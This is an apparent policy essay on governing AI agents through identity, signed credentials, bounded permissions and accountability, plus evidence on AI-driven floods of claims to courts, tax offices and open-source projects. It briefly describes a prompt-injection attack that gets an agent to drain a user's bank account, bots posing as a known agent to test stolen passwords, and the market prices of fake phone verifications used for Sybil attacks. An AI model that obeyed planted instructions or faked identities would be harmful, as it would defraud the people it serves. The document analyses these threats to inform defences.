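# Governing Autonomous AI Agents Through Identity, Bounded Permissions and Attestation

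## AI agents, the people behind them, and what a stranger needs to know

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, acting through tools and with some autonomy. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, the sort of model behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as working in a loop, in which it plans how to make progress on the task, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The model does the planning. Software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and it may also pause for a person's approval. Other software, called the scaffold, gives the model particular tools, such as a memory or a web browser. A chatbot that only drafts a letter of complaint is not an agent in this sense, but a system would be if it also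 found the right office, filled in the form, detected that the website had rejected it because a reference number was missing, looked the number up and filed again.

People and firms now use agents to shop, book travel, write code and fill in forms, but the offices and companies that deal with these agents built their procedures for humans. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), which summarises a workshop of lawyers, technologists and former officials, current authentication and logging practices are based on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each action online. One proposed remedy is to give every agent an identity, limited authority and signed claims that others can check. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) suggest, for instance, that agents register with a third party that can trace each one to a legally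 responsible person.

### How much agents do online

Estimates of agent activity differ enormously, mostly because they count different things. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a 2026 post for the network company Cloudflare, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear announced that more than 50% of internet traffic is now non-human. They present this as a threshold for "agent traffic", and Hadfield and colleagues cite it as a sign that agents are proliferating. It is a poor measure of that because it counts every kind of automated visitor, including the crawlers that copy web pages in bulk. Among the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 were for training AI models, rather than for carrying out a task on someone's behalf.

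A direct count of agents is far lower. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, examined 9.8 million website visitors over 30 days ending in late November. Assistants that browse and act on a person's behalf made up 0.2% of them, and bots 44%. Packer's detection service was two months old and had a few dozen customers, who had probably signed up because they had trouble with bots. The service counts only agents that use a full web browser, so it misses any that connect through a programming interface. The 0.2% is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

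Agent traffic may not stay small. Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, reports that the security firm HUMAN Security counted 2.6 times as many agent requests in October as in September on the sites it protects, and roughly eight times as many as in August. Much of the rise came from Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September. Most of this activity is still reading. Only 1.9% of the October requests reached a checkout, close to the 2.1% for checkout and payment in the August edition of HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026). But because total requests grew roughly eightfold while that share held nearly steady, agents attempted many more purchases. Shops, media and travel sites received more than 98% of the August traffic, so these numbers provide almost no evidence about tax offices, courts or insurers.

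### The parties to a tax appeal

Suppose a homeowner thinks her property-tax valuation is too high. She tells an agent to appeal it and to pay a filing fee of up to 50 euros. She is the agent's *principal*, the person on whose behalf it acts. The *operator* is the company that provides the app and runs the agent on its servers. The *model developer* trained the underlying model and may be a different company. The municipal tax office that receives the appeal and the payment company that handles the fee are both *counterparties*.

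These roles can be combined or shared. If the homeowner downloads a model and runs the agent on her own laptop, she is both principal and operator. If her agent hands the search for comparable house prices to a second agent, run by another firm, there are two operators and a chain of delegated authority. One product may also be working for thousands of people at once. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, therefore use the term agent *instance* for the model and its software as set up for one user, with that user's history and tools. The tax office might have good reason to treat two instances of the same product differently, since one may be acting for a careful homeowner and the other for a fraudster.

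### Why training the model does not settle the matter

Alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers and users intend, surely makes agents more reliable. But Chan and colleagues point out that if a user tells an agent to do something illegal, no alignment technique can guarantee to the counterparty that a person will answer for it. Training changes the likelihood of a harmful act without giving the injured party anyone to pursue afterwards.

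An agent can faithfully serve a principal who is cheating the tax office, so even well-aligned agents should be linked to the people behind them. Chan and colleagues compare alignment to driver training, the systems they want to build around agents to traffic lights and speed cameras, and the link between an agent and a person to a licence plate.

Developers also train models to refuse fraud, whoever asks for it. That training matters, but it helps the tax office only if the office knows that such a model is at work, and all it sees is a completed form. The office would also have to check any claim that a well-trained model prepared the form, and users who modify and run their own agents can undo what the developer did. Counterparties therefore need something besides alignment, though it remains to be shown that identity, permissions and attestation can supply it. Chan and colleagues regard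 the two approaches as often complementary.

### Five questions for the tax office

When the appeal arrives, the tax office needs to find out five things: who sent this agent (identity), whether it is the agent it claims to be (authentication), what it may do (authorisation), what anyone can prove about it (attestation) and who is responsible if it goes wrong (accountability). The first three are long-standing concerns in computer security, and NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency, covers how to apply them to agents. People often treat the five as one question, but in practice answering one doesn't settle the others, and each needs its own tools.

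To establish identity, the appeal might carry an agent identifier, a label that a registry's records link to the homeowner. The office can then look up who sent the agent, but it can't be sure that the software submitting the form is the agent the label belongs to, because anyone who has seen a label can copy it. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a large-scale case. In one October week, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and returned errors. Attackers were testing stolen passwords, and their fake agent generated about one and a half times as much traffic as all the genuine agents that the security firm Cequence counted across five industries that week.

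Authentication closes this gap, and the standard tool is a *digital signature*. The operator keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Its software combines the private key with a message to produce a short string, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the message. The check fails if even one character of the message changes, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key. In Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signing web requests, the website fetches the operator's public keys from a fixed address and checks each signature against them. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports a security researcher's observation that Meta began signing some Muse requests around 12 October, though only a small number so far. Such signing is rare. Lagonsin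 (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions that the security firm Arkose Labs observed between July and September included no verified disclosure of identity.

A valid signature on a Muse request shows that it came from whoever holds Meta's private key, presumably Meta. More than 10 million people have set up a Muse agent, and the signature does not show a shop which of them wants the shoes, or whether that person agreed to buy anything. In the tax case, the office can be certain that the operator's genuine agent filed the appeal without knowing whether the homeowner asked for one.

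The common tool for authorisation is an *access token*. The homeowner logs in to the tax office's website and consents to certain acts, and the website issues a string of characters that her agent presents in place of her password. The token can limit the agent to one appeal, for this house, before the end of the month. The payment company can issue another token that lets the agent spend up to 50 euros. The homeowner can cancel a token early, which is called *revocation*, but this works only if the party receiving the token checks whether it is still valid. OAuth, the best-known standard for such tokens, already lets people connect one online service to another without sharing a password.

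An agent with valid tokens may still be acting on somebody else's wishes. Chan and colleagues give the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read and so gets it to drain the user's bank account. If the agent has authority to make payments, the bank receives a request from a genuine agent acting within its permissions. Similarly, the tax office can confirm that the homeowner's agent may file an appeal, but not whether the agent is running the software its operator advertises or whether the comparable house prices in the appeal are real.

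An attestation is a signed claim about an agent, its software or a fact, which a counterparty can check. The attester is the party or device that signs it. One common form is the *certificate*, a signed document that attaches a claim to a particular key or system. Web browsers use certificates to confirm that a site controls the address it uses. For agents, Chan and colleagues imagine certificates about which tools an agent can reach, how much autonomy it has, and how it handles sensitive information. These certificates also need to be revocable, because a claim about an agent's software may become false when the software changes. The signature on a certificate proves who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't prove that the claim is true. For that, a counterparty has to rely on the attester's competence and honesty.

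An agent can pass every check and still cause harm. Even if the land registry has signed the house prices and an independent auditor has signed a statement about the software, the agent could attach the wrong file to the appeal and publish a tenant's bank details on the office's public register. If the operator is a company with no assets and the homeowner blames the operator, the tenant will have nobody to pay for the damage, despite having plenty of proof.

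Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain an agent's act and bear its consequences. It depends largely on law and money, but records help to establish what happened. A *tamper-evident log* is a list of events in which each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. Editing an old entry changes its fingerprint and, in turn, every later one, so anyone who kept a copy of a recent fingerprint can detect the edit. The log cannot prevent someone from writing a false entry. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the aim of such record-keeping as tracing an action to the software identity that performed it, and from there to the human authority that delegated the permission. Sometimes this is possible without any special system. The agents behind the 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging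 Face were eventually traced to OpenAI, but Hadfield and colleagues expect harder cases, in which the culprit has hidden the evidence.

Establishing who is accountable for an agent does not always answer the rest of the five questions. For example, an insurer could promise to cover any loss that an operator's agents cause, while the operator keeps its customers' names private. The insurer would answer for the harm, but the counterparty would never learn who sent the agent. That might be enough for many purchases, but not for the tax appeal if only the owner has the right to appeal.

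### The case in six premises

The case for governing agents by these means needs all of the following:

1. Effort no longer limits volume. An appeal used to cost the homeowner an evening, and that friction kept the number of appeals down. Without it, offices face agentic flooding, a surge of requests that strains the service receiving them.
2. Counterparties can tell one agent from another and, where it matters, find out whom it acts for.
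3. Principals can limit an agent's authority, and the limits hold.
4. Counterparties can check claims about an agent and about the facts it puts forward.
5. When an agent causes harm, someone able to pay will answer for it.
6. The costs to privacy and openness are acceptable.

A critic can attack each premise separately. Most of the urgency comes from the first. If it is false, the tax office would still want to know whom to pursue over a dishonest appeal, but it could keep treating agents' letters much as it treats everyone else's. The second, third and fourth depend largely on engineering and on whether anyone adopts the tools, and the Arkose figure suggests that adoption has a very long way to go. The fifth could fail even if every signature is valid, as the tenant found.

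The sixth is a value judgment, and the proposal could fail on it even if the other five are true. Chan and colleagues grant that losing anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and conclude that tying agents to legal identities will not suit every use. Hadfield and colleagues, who favour agent identifiers, point to a burden on people who use no agent. A homeowner who fills in the appeal form herself, for example, may have to prove that she is not software.

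## The assumption that human action is scarce

No law limits how many appeals a town's tax office may receive, and the town hires staff for the number it usually gets. The first premise of the case is that AI is removing the effort that kept this number down. That effort had several functions, and AI may not affect them all equally, so it helps to identify them before assessing the premise.

### What effort did for institutions

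The effort of dealing with government held down the number of requests it received. In 2015, the public administration scholars Moynihan, Herd and Harvey divided this burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs. The homeowner has to find out that she can challenge her valuation, gather comparable prices, fill in the form, and put up with rejections and unanswered calls. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) matches each kind of cost to something agents can do, such as summarising the rules, attaching the documents or checking on the case.

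A planning dispute in Sydney shows how suddenly public submissions can exceed past levels. According to RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*, no development application to the city had drawn more than 800 submissions until May 2026, when the operators of a go-kart track with a threatened lease appealed to their followers. With help from AI, supporters sent 3,682 submissions totalling 345,000 words, which the operator estimated would take council staff 45 days to read. But the submissions averaged only about 94 words, which most people could write unaided in a few minutes, so the social-media appeal may have mattered as much as the AI.

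Readers could also learn about senders from the effort behind their messages. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 account of signalling, an act is informative about a quality when it is easier for people who have that quality. A programmer who understands the job can write a tailored cover letter in less time, so such letters help employers pick out good programmers. Similarly, a politician who receives hundreds of individually written letters can infer that hundreds of people care. That inference failed in Southern California in June 2025, when an air-quality board received more than 20,000 emails against a plan to phase out gas appliances and rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5. A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly reports that an AI-powered advocacy platform generated the emails. When the agency contacted a sample of the supposed senders, residents replied that they hadn't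 known anyone was using their names.

Scarce effort also limited how fully governments enforced the law. The economists Gary Becker, in 1968, and George Stigler, in 1970, treated enforcement as a cost to the state, and catching every offender would cost more than it is worth. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that AI agents could enable what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain called "perfect enforcement", in which the authorities discover and penalise even trivial infractions. Kolt worries that this would leave no room for civil disobedience, and that people who want to challenge a bad law might be punished before they could get to court. This forecast concerns systems far more capable than today's, but enforcement has already become easier for private people. Schmitz and colleagues record organised campaigns in the United States that submitted challenges to voter registrations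 in bulk.

The time it took to write something also gave others time to review it. O'Reilly cites Tim Hoffman, a maintainer of the Matplotlib software library, who points out that AI has made code easy to generate while a few core developers still review it by hand. Reviewers can also fall behind when submissions get longer, even if the number of submissions stays the same. Some individual letters to German social courts now run to more than 4,000 pages.

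### From cheaper claims to more claims

The argument that agents will overwhelm institutions has four steps:

1. Effort limits how many requests people make.
2. Agents reduce that effort.
3. People therefore make more requests.
4. The capacity to deal with requests does not grow to match.

The effort has fallen. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* (2026), Tom Loosemore, a consultant on public services, describes asking an agent whether the council tax band for his house was fair. The agent reported that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested next steps. Loosemore stopped it there, but estimates that a complete appeal would have taken one click and cost about 12p. Older evidence also suggests that people ask for more when asking gets easier. Schmitz and colleagues mention an app for requesting municipal services in Boston that led to a 33% increase in reports years before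 ChatGPT existed.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a person files a claim if

chance of success × value of success > cost of filing.

Suppose 10,000 homeowners can each file a claim for free, with a one-in-five chance of saving 300 euros. The expected gain is 60 euros each. Filing also takes time and bother, a burden equivalent to losing between 0 and 200 euros, spread evenly across the homeowners. Those with a burden below 60 euros file, which is 60/200 of them, or 3,000 people. If agents cut everyone's burden to a fifth, it ranges from 0 to 40 euros, and all 10,000 file. If each claim takes an official an hour, the work grows from 3,000 hours a year to 10,000, or from roughly two full-time officials to six.

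Claims rise as costs fall, but only until everyone has filed. Halving the costs, so that they run from 0 to 100 euros, brings in 6,000 claims. Once the highest cost is down to 60 euros, everyone files, and further cuts add no claims. The size of a flood therefore depends on how many people the old costs kept out and on whether each of them can file more than once. A homeowner can typically appeal one valuation a year, but one person can send a hundred freedom-of-information requests.

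In the model, weak claims also multiply fastest. Someone with an expected gain of 20 euros had a 10% chance of filing under the old costs and has a 50% chance under the new ones, a fivefold increase. For an expected gain of 60 euros, the increase is a little over threefold. People who expected to gain 200 euros were already filing. The average quality of an office's claims could therefore drop even though many of the new claimants have good cases.

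Real people don't calculate like this. Many never learn that they could claim, and others feel ashamed to. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the rational-actor model often describes whole populations accurately. They add that agents could also raise the left-hand side of the inequality by writing a more persuasive letter or finding every entitlement the applicant has.

### Eighty-four surges in public services

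Schmitz and colleagues looked for agentic flooding in 12 countries, from Estonia to Brazil, and in 13 areas of government, including benefits, tax, courts and freedom of information. For each combination of country and area, a language model with web search listed services that AI might be flooding. This produced 2,288 candidates. Models then spent up to five rounds researching nearly all of these and criticising the results, and the first author reviewed each case that the models recommended keeping or removing.

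A case had to meet three criteria to enter the dataset. AI had to plausibly make requests easier, for example by drafting a complaint that a person can submit online. An official statement or another good source had to show a matching change in demand, and a rise in the volume figures alone did not count. The agency or a reputable outside source, such as a newspaper or professional journal, also had to attribute the change to the public's use of AI. Fewer than one in twenty cases passed, leaving 84 across 11 jurisdictions. Officials made the attribution in 58 of them. Courts and legal services accounted for the most cases, with 19.

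In 87% of the cases, the flooding came from language models making legally sophisticated text easy to produce. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%, and both happened in half. This pattern may partly reflect what officials notice. A caseworker can recognise a chatbot's prose in a ten-page complaint, but a short online form looks the same whoever filled it in. An office that receives more of these forms may not suspect AI.

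One of the more serious cases, objections to property valuations in the Netherlands, is nearly the same as the homeowner's. Others involve German social courts, some of which attribute most of a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. In all these cases, each successful claim is worth money or obliges the state to do something, and the number of claims had stayed low mainly because claiming was difficult.

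From such cases and research on earlier surges, Schmitz and colleagues build a risk matrix of 13 factors. Some concern how likely a flood is, such as how capable and accessible agents are, how easily an agent can get through the website, how much effort a claim used to take and how much a claimant stands to gain. The rest concern how bad a flood would be. An office that receives structured data can process some cases automatically, whereas one that must by law answer every letter has few ways to reduce the work. A property-tax appeal would score high on effort and gain, though a limit of one appeal per house would reduce the risk. The matrix is only a checklist so far, since the researchers neither placed their 84 cases in it nor tested whether it predicts anything.

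Governments responded explicitly to the flooding in 56% of the cases, usually with small measures. In 25% they introduced AI tools of their own, such as software to detect fake medical certificates in Brazil. In 17% they added friction. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japan blocked submissions to a consultation from some internet addresses. In another 15% they changed the design of the service. South Korea, for example, introduced a way to check whether the case numbers in a court filing are real.

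The study cannot show how common flooding is, because it collected only positive cases and did not measure what share of all services it had examined. It also cannot show how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 of the 84 cases include figures on volume over time, and some of those figures start rising before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Schmitz and colleagues argue that anyone who doubts AI's role must assume that officials and journalists in many countries independently made the same mistake. But the attributions may not be independent, since officials everywhere have read the same news stories about AI. The dataset is good evidence that people who run public services in many places believe AI is adding to their work. They are well placed to know, but measuring the effect takes other methods.

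### Lawsuits without lawyers

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without a lawyer accounted for about 11% of cases from 2005 to 2022. Their share was 11.4% in the 2023 fiscal year, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. Their filings rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) counts 29,323 for 2026 by May. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, finds a similar rise in the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer, from 11.3% to 16.9%, which persists after adjusting for earlier trends.

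Shah and Levy explain this with a richer version of the filing model, in which a would-be litigant can hire a lawyer, sue alone or do nothing. If AI makes legal documents easier to produce, self-representation should grow most where paperwork is the main obstacle. They divided 86 types of case by how often people represented themselves before AI. The self-represented share rose sharply in types where it was already high, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and barely moved in the others, such as patents and product liability.

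The new cases also create more work for courts. In the spring of 2025, cases without a lawyer averaged 23.3 docket entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Because the number of cases also grew, total entries per court rose by 158%. The cases took no longer to resolve than before.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that none of this proves AI is responsible. Filings began rising in 2021, after the pandemic dip. Household debt was growing, and in 2025 federal agencies dropped many of the enforcement cases they used to bring for people who can't afford to sue. The response also reads Shah and Levy's data as showing a rise from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, so hard times may have had a similar effect before.

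These are reasonable doubts, and Shah and Levy say that they have not identified a causal effect. But the other explanations don't fit the details well. The retreat from enforcement came too late to explain the jump in 2024. People who fall behind on their debts mostly end up as defendants, so hardship should increase the number of defendants without lawyers. That number fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896, while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers nearly doubled. Hardship may well account for some of the new plaintiffs.

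The direct evidence of AI use is weaker. Shah and Levy ran a detector on 1,600 complaints and found AI-generated text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law points out that such detectors can be unreliable and that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for this one did not cover legal text. If the sample consists of self-represented filings, as Georgetown Law's response describes it, the 18% is also much smaller than the surge, which made up about 44% of 2025 filings when measured against the old average. Some people may have used a chatbot for advice and written the complaint themselves, or edited its draft enough to escape detection. AI probably explains a good part of the surge, but nobody has shown how much.

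### Cover letters that no longer sort applicants

Researchers have measured the loss of a signal most carefully on Freelancer.com, where programmers and other freelancers bid for short jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used a language model to score how closely each written proposal matched the job posting, and click data to estimate how long it took to write. Before language models became common, tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job, much as Spence's theory predicts. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of being hired by as much as cutting the bid by $26, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. After language models arrived, employers were willing to pay far less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job.

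Galdin and Silbert estimated the consequences by building a model of the earlier market and removing the written signal from it entirely. In the model, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Because the simulation assumes a complete loss of the signal, these figures are probably closer to an upper limit than to what has happened. Total welfare fell by only 1%, and employers gained slightly because they paid lower wages.

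*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied what happened when the same website introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the study compared workers with and without access, before and after the launch. Access made letters more tailored. Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Employers relied more on workers' past ratings instead, and the correlation between ratings and replies rose by 22%. The study found no change in overall hiring or wages over its eight months.

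Freelancer.com also limits how many bids a worker can make each month, from 6 on the free plan to 100 on the one that included the tool, but the signal from cover letters still collapsed. An institution that caps volume may still lose the information that effort used to provide and have to find it elsewhere. Past ratings are harder to fake than a cover letter, but newcomers don't have any.

### Contributions to open-source software

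Anyone can propose a change to an open-source program by submitting a *pull request*. The project's maintainers, often volunteers, review it and either merge it into the code or reject it. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller et al., 2026) compared activity in 294 popular projects in 2025 with a forecast based on the previous two years. Pull requests were 6.8% above the forecast, or about 520 extra a week. The share of pull requests merged from people who contributed to a project only once was 18% lower than expected.

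An increase of 6.8% is not the deluge the title suggests. By the study's estimates, regular contributors sent nearly 500 of the extra pull requests each week and one-time contributors about 25. Reports of bugs and other issues fell by 8%, although the researchers had expected a rise. The study has no comparison group, so its estimate of AI's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) concludes that the problem may be less severe across open source than it looks to affected maintainers, although they have good reason to feel overwhelmed.

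One such project, the data-transfer tool curl, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. As AI-written reports came in, the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty, according to Afroz and colleagues. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with new accounts. The project stopped offering rewards at the end of January 2026.

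Reports kept arriving in large numbers even after the junk ones disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%, while reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025. He adds in a later post, *ignore the slop*, that every one of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI to some extent. In *The pressure*, he says the rate is four to five times that of 2024, or more than one report a day. He spends almost all his days on them and worries about his colleagues' health. He can't ignore the reports, since most describe real problems in software that runs on billions of devices.

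Better AI solved curl's quality problem but made its capacity problem worse, so there is little reason to expect flooding to end once models stop making things up.

### Whether capacity can keep up

Institutions can expand their capacity over time, but some take longer than others. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed temporarily in 2023 when it received five times its usual submissions, but a magazine can hire more editors. Only Congress can add federal judges, as Shah and Levy note, and it has rarely done so.

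Reviewers can also use AI, but the results so far are modest. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examines pull requests that GitHub's Copilot reviewed. Copilot's review was associated with a roughly 4% higher chance of merging at any given moment, which is too small to offset a doubling of submissions. The gain did not extend to bot-written pull requests, whose chance of merging was 21.5% lower. Stenberg finds that AI reviewers often catch problems that people miss, but he still wants a person to approve every change. Government offices face legal limits on automated decisions. These limits and habits could change, and AI review will probably improve along with AI writing, so the claim that capacity can't keep pace is more likely to hold for the next few years than for the next twenty.

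Most public services are still coping. Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain in their cases to be moderate. They think an operational collapse is unlikely because governments can always make applying harder again, though this is less reassuring for the people who need the services than for the offices that run them.

### Who presses send

Almost none of this evidence concerns agents in the strict sense. In most of the government cases, a chatbot drafted the text and a person submitted it. Schmitz and colleagues count chatbots as agents because most can use tools such as web search, but they found no sign yet of more sophisticated use, such as software navigating government websites on its own.

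The filing model works the same whether a person or an agent sends the letter, since a letter that is easier to write makes a claim easier to file either way. But the remedy depends heavily on who sends it. If the homeowner pastes a chatbot's letter into the form herself, the tax office is dealing with a human visitor, and a system of agent identifiers would have nothing to identify. Today's floods are a reason to think about how much each person may file, with or without software, and would become a reason to identify agents if agents took over the sending. Sending is a small part of the effort of one appeal, but it is most of what stops a person from making a hundred requests, so handing it to agents would matter most in services that set no limit per person.

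### The people whom friction kept out

In the model, 7,000 homeowners with the same expected gain as everyone else did not appeal, because they had less time or found the forms harder. When agents help them appeal, the office has more work but the town's tax becomes fairer. Loosemore calls the old arrangement unfair and politically convenient, and Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing that some governments knowingly keep procedures burdensome to hold down claims.

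Some friction may be justified. The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that a tiresome procedure can direct help to those who need it most, because others won't bother. This works only if the neediest people are also the most willing and able to persist. Often they aren't, because friction is hardest on people who are poor or struggle with computers. These people could benefit most from agents if they can get them, but the most capable agents cost money.

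The surge in court filings has also probably not helped many of the people filing. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says litigants without lawyers still very rarely win. Georgetown Law replies that, by the study's own figures, they now lose somewhat less often and settle somewhat more.

Faster processing will not be enough if the new claims are valid. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions budgets for benefits based on how many people have claimed them in the past. If everyone entitled to a benefit claimed it, the department would run short of money, however quickly computers approved the claims.

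## What could replace effort as a limit on volume

If effort no longer limits the number of requests, an office can find another limit or handle more requests. Schmitz and colleagues think precedent supports both approaches. Fees and caps take effect much faster than new staff or software, but they make a service harder to use for the people who need it. Most of the options also depend on knowing who is asking, including some that seem unrelated to identity.

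### Fees and deposits

A fee can limit the number of appeals when agents reduce the effort of filing. In the filing model, agents cut the burden of an appeal to between 0 and 40 euros, below the expected gain of 60 euros, so all 10,000 homeowners filed. If the office charges 48 euros, only the 3,000 people with a burden below 12 euros still gain by filing, which is as many as filed before agents. The fee also raises 144,000 euros, which could pay for reviewing the appeals.

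But the fee keeps out different people. The effort of claiming deterred homeowners who were short of time or found the forms hard, while the fee deters those who can't spare 48 euros for a one-in-five chance of 300. The model leaves out this effect of the fee because it treats a euro as worth the same to everyone. The fee also blocks good claims over small sums, such as 40 euros, because it is more than the claimant could recover.

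A refundable deposit discourages weak appeals better than the fee does. Suppose the office takes 60 euros and returns it if the appeal succeeds. A homeowner with a one-in-five chance of success loses 48 euros on average, the same as with the fee. One with a four-in-five chance loses 12 euros on average, and one with a one-in-twenty chance loses 57. But a poor homeowner still needs 60 euros up front, and an office that keeps the deposits earns money from every rejection.

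Offices can waive a fee for people on low incomes or make the first request free, but either way they need to know who is asking. A waiver requires evidence of the person's income, and a free first request lets people avoid the fee entirely if they can return under new names.

Fees are less troubling between businesses. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect social media platforms to start charging for posts, and point to a Cloudflare feature that lets websites charge agents for reading their pages. Such fees follow the economist Arthur Pigou's principle that people should pay for the costs they impose on others. Fees don't ensure that scarce goods are distributed fairly, however. The engineer in DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human* gives the example of agents with money to spend buying up event tickets. The World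 Foundation has an interest in this argument because it promotes an identity system as the remedy, but the argument is sound wherever tickets sell for less than resellers can get.

### Paying in computing time

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed making senders spend computing time, rather than money, on each email. Before sending an email, the sender's computer has to solve a puzzle derived from the message, the time and the recipient's address. The puzzle must be moderately hard to solve and easy to check, and solving many together must not reduce the work needed for each one. In their example, solving takes 10 seconds and checking takes a hundredth of a second. Someone writing to a friend would barely notice the delay, but a computer running all day could send only 8,640 emails.

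In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They estimated that a spammer needed to earn about two dollars a day from each computer, including a wage, and might be able to charge 0.1 cents per email. Each puzzle would therefore have to take about 43 seconds, which limits a computer to 2,000 emails a day. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, so the limit looks harmless to legitimate senders.

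However, spammers also hijack other people's computers. If they controlled a million of them, keeping spam down to 1% of email would require a puzzle of nearly six minutes for each message, which would limit each computer to 250 emails a day. That limit is only about four times the average legitimate use, and records from a large British internet provider showed that many honest customers would have had to send less. Laurie and Clayton conclude that a workable scheme would have to excuse legitimate senders from some puzzles, so it would need a way to recognise them.

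Computing time is even less suitable for rationing claims. A spam email earned a fraction of a cent, while an appeal in the filing model is worth 60 euros on average. Laurie and Clayton estimate that a computer costs about a dollar a day to run, so a puzzle expensive enough to deter the appeal would occupy the homeowner's laptop for about two months.

### Quotas and the Sybil attack

A quota gives everyone the same number of free requests, whatever their income. It doesn't stop thousands of people from sending one freedom-of-information request each, though it does stop one person from sending a hundred, and that person may be a journalist with good reasons. Schmitz and colleagues add that limiting the number of requests is unlikely to help when requests become more complex, so a German social court would still receive its 4,000-page letters.

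An office can enforce a quota only by counting something that people can't easily create more of. The tax office can allow one appeal per house because it can check each house against the land register. An online consultation may have only user accounts to count, which are as easy to replace as the accounts curl banned. Creating many false identities to get around a per-person limit is called a Sybil attack.

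*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows how hard it is to stop one person from posing as many in a network whose members know each other only through messages. Digital signatures let a member recognise the same key again, but one person can have a thousand keys. Without a trusted authority, members can only test newcomers themselves or rely on others to vouch for them.

A test has to demand something that one computer could not do under two names, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. This fails in two ways:

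- An attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as a hundred members.
- If the tests don't all happen at the same moment, one computer can take them in turn and pass as any number of members.

Vouching has similar problems. If ten vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, ten conspirators can admit as many invented members as they like. Even a lone attacker with a weak computer can present one name to ten honest members, another name to the next ten, and so on. With C honest members and q vouchers required, the attacker gets C/q false names, rounded down, or 10,000 in a network of 100,000 honest members that requires ten vouchers.

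Under Douceur's result, members could still rule out the attack if they all had nearly equal resources, tested every identity simultaneously, and required more vouchers than there were dishonest members in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for large networks, which leaves a trusted authority as the remaining option. But an authority helps only if it gives each person at most one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this.

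### The price of a false identity

A quota can still be useful if false identities are expensive. The cost of getting around it is

(number of submissions ÷ quota per identity) × price of a false identity.

With a quota of one and false identities at 30 cents each, 10,000 submissions cost $3,000.

That price is realistic for websites that check phone numbers. Many websites text a code to each new user, so phone companies in effect serve as the authority that limits identities. Vendors with racks of SIM cards sell access to these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the prices daily for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives averages for the year to July 2025, from which the cost of 10,000 identities follows:

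| Country | Price per verification | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
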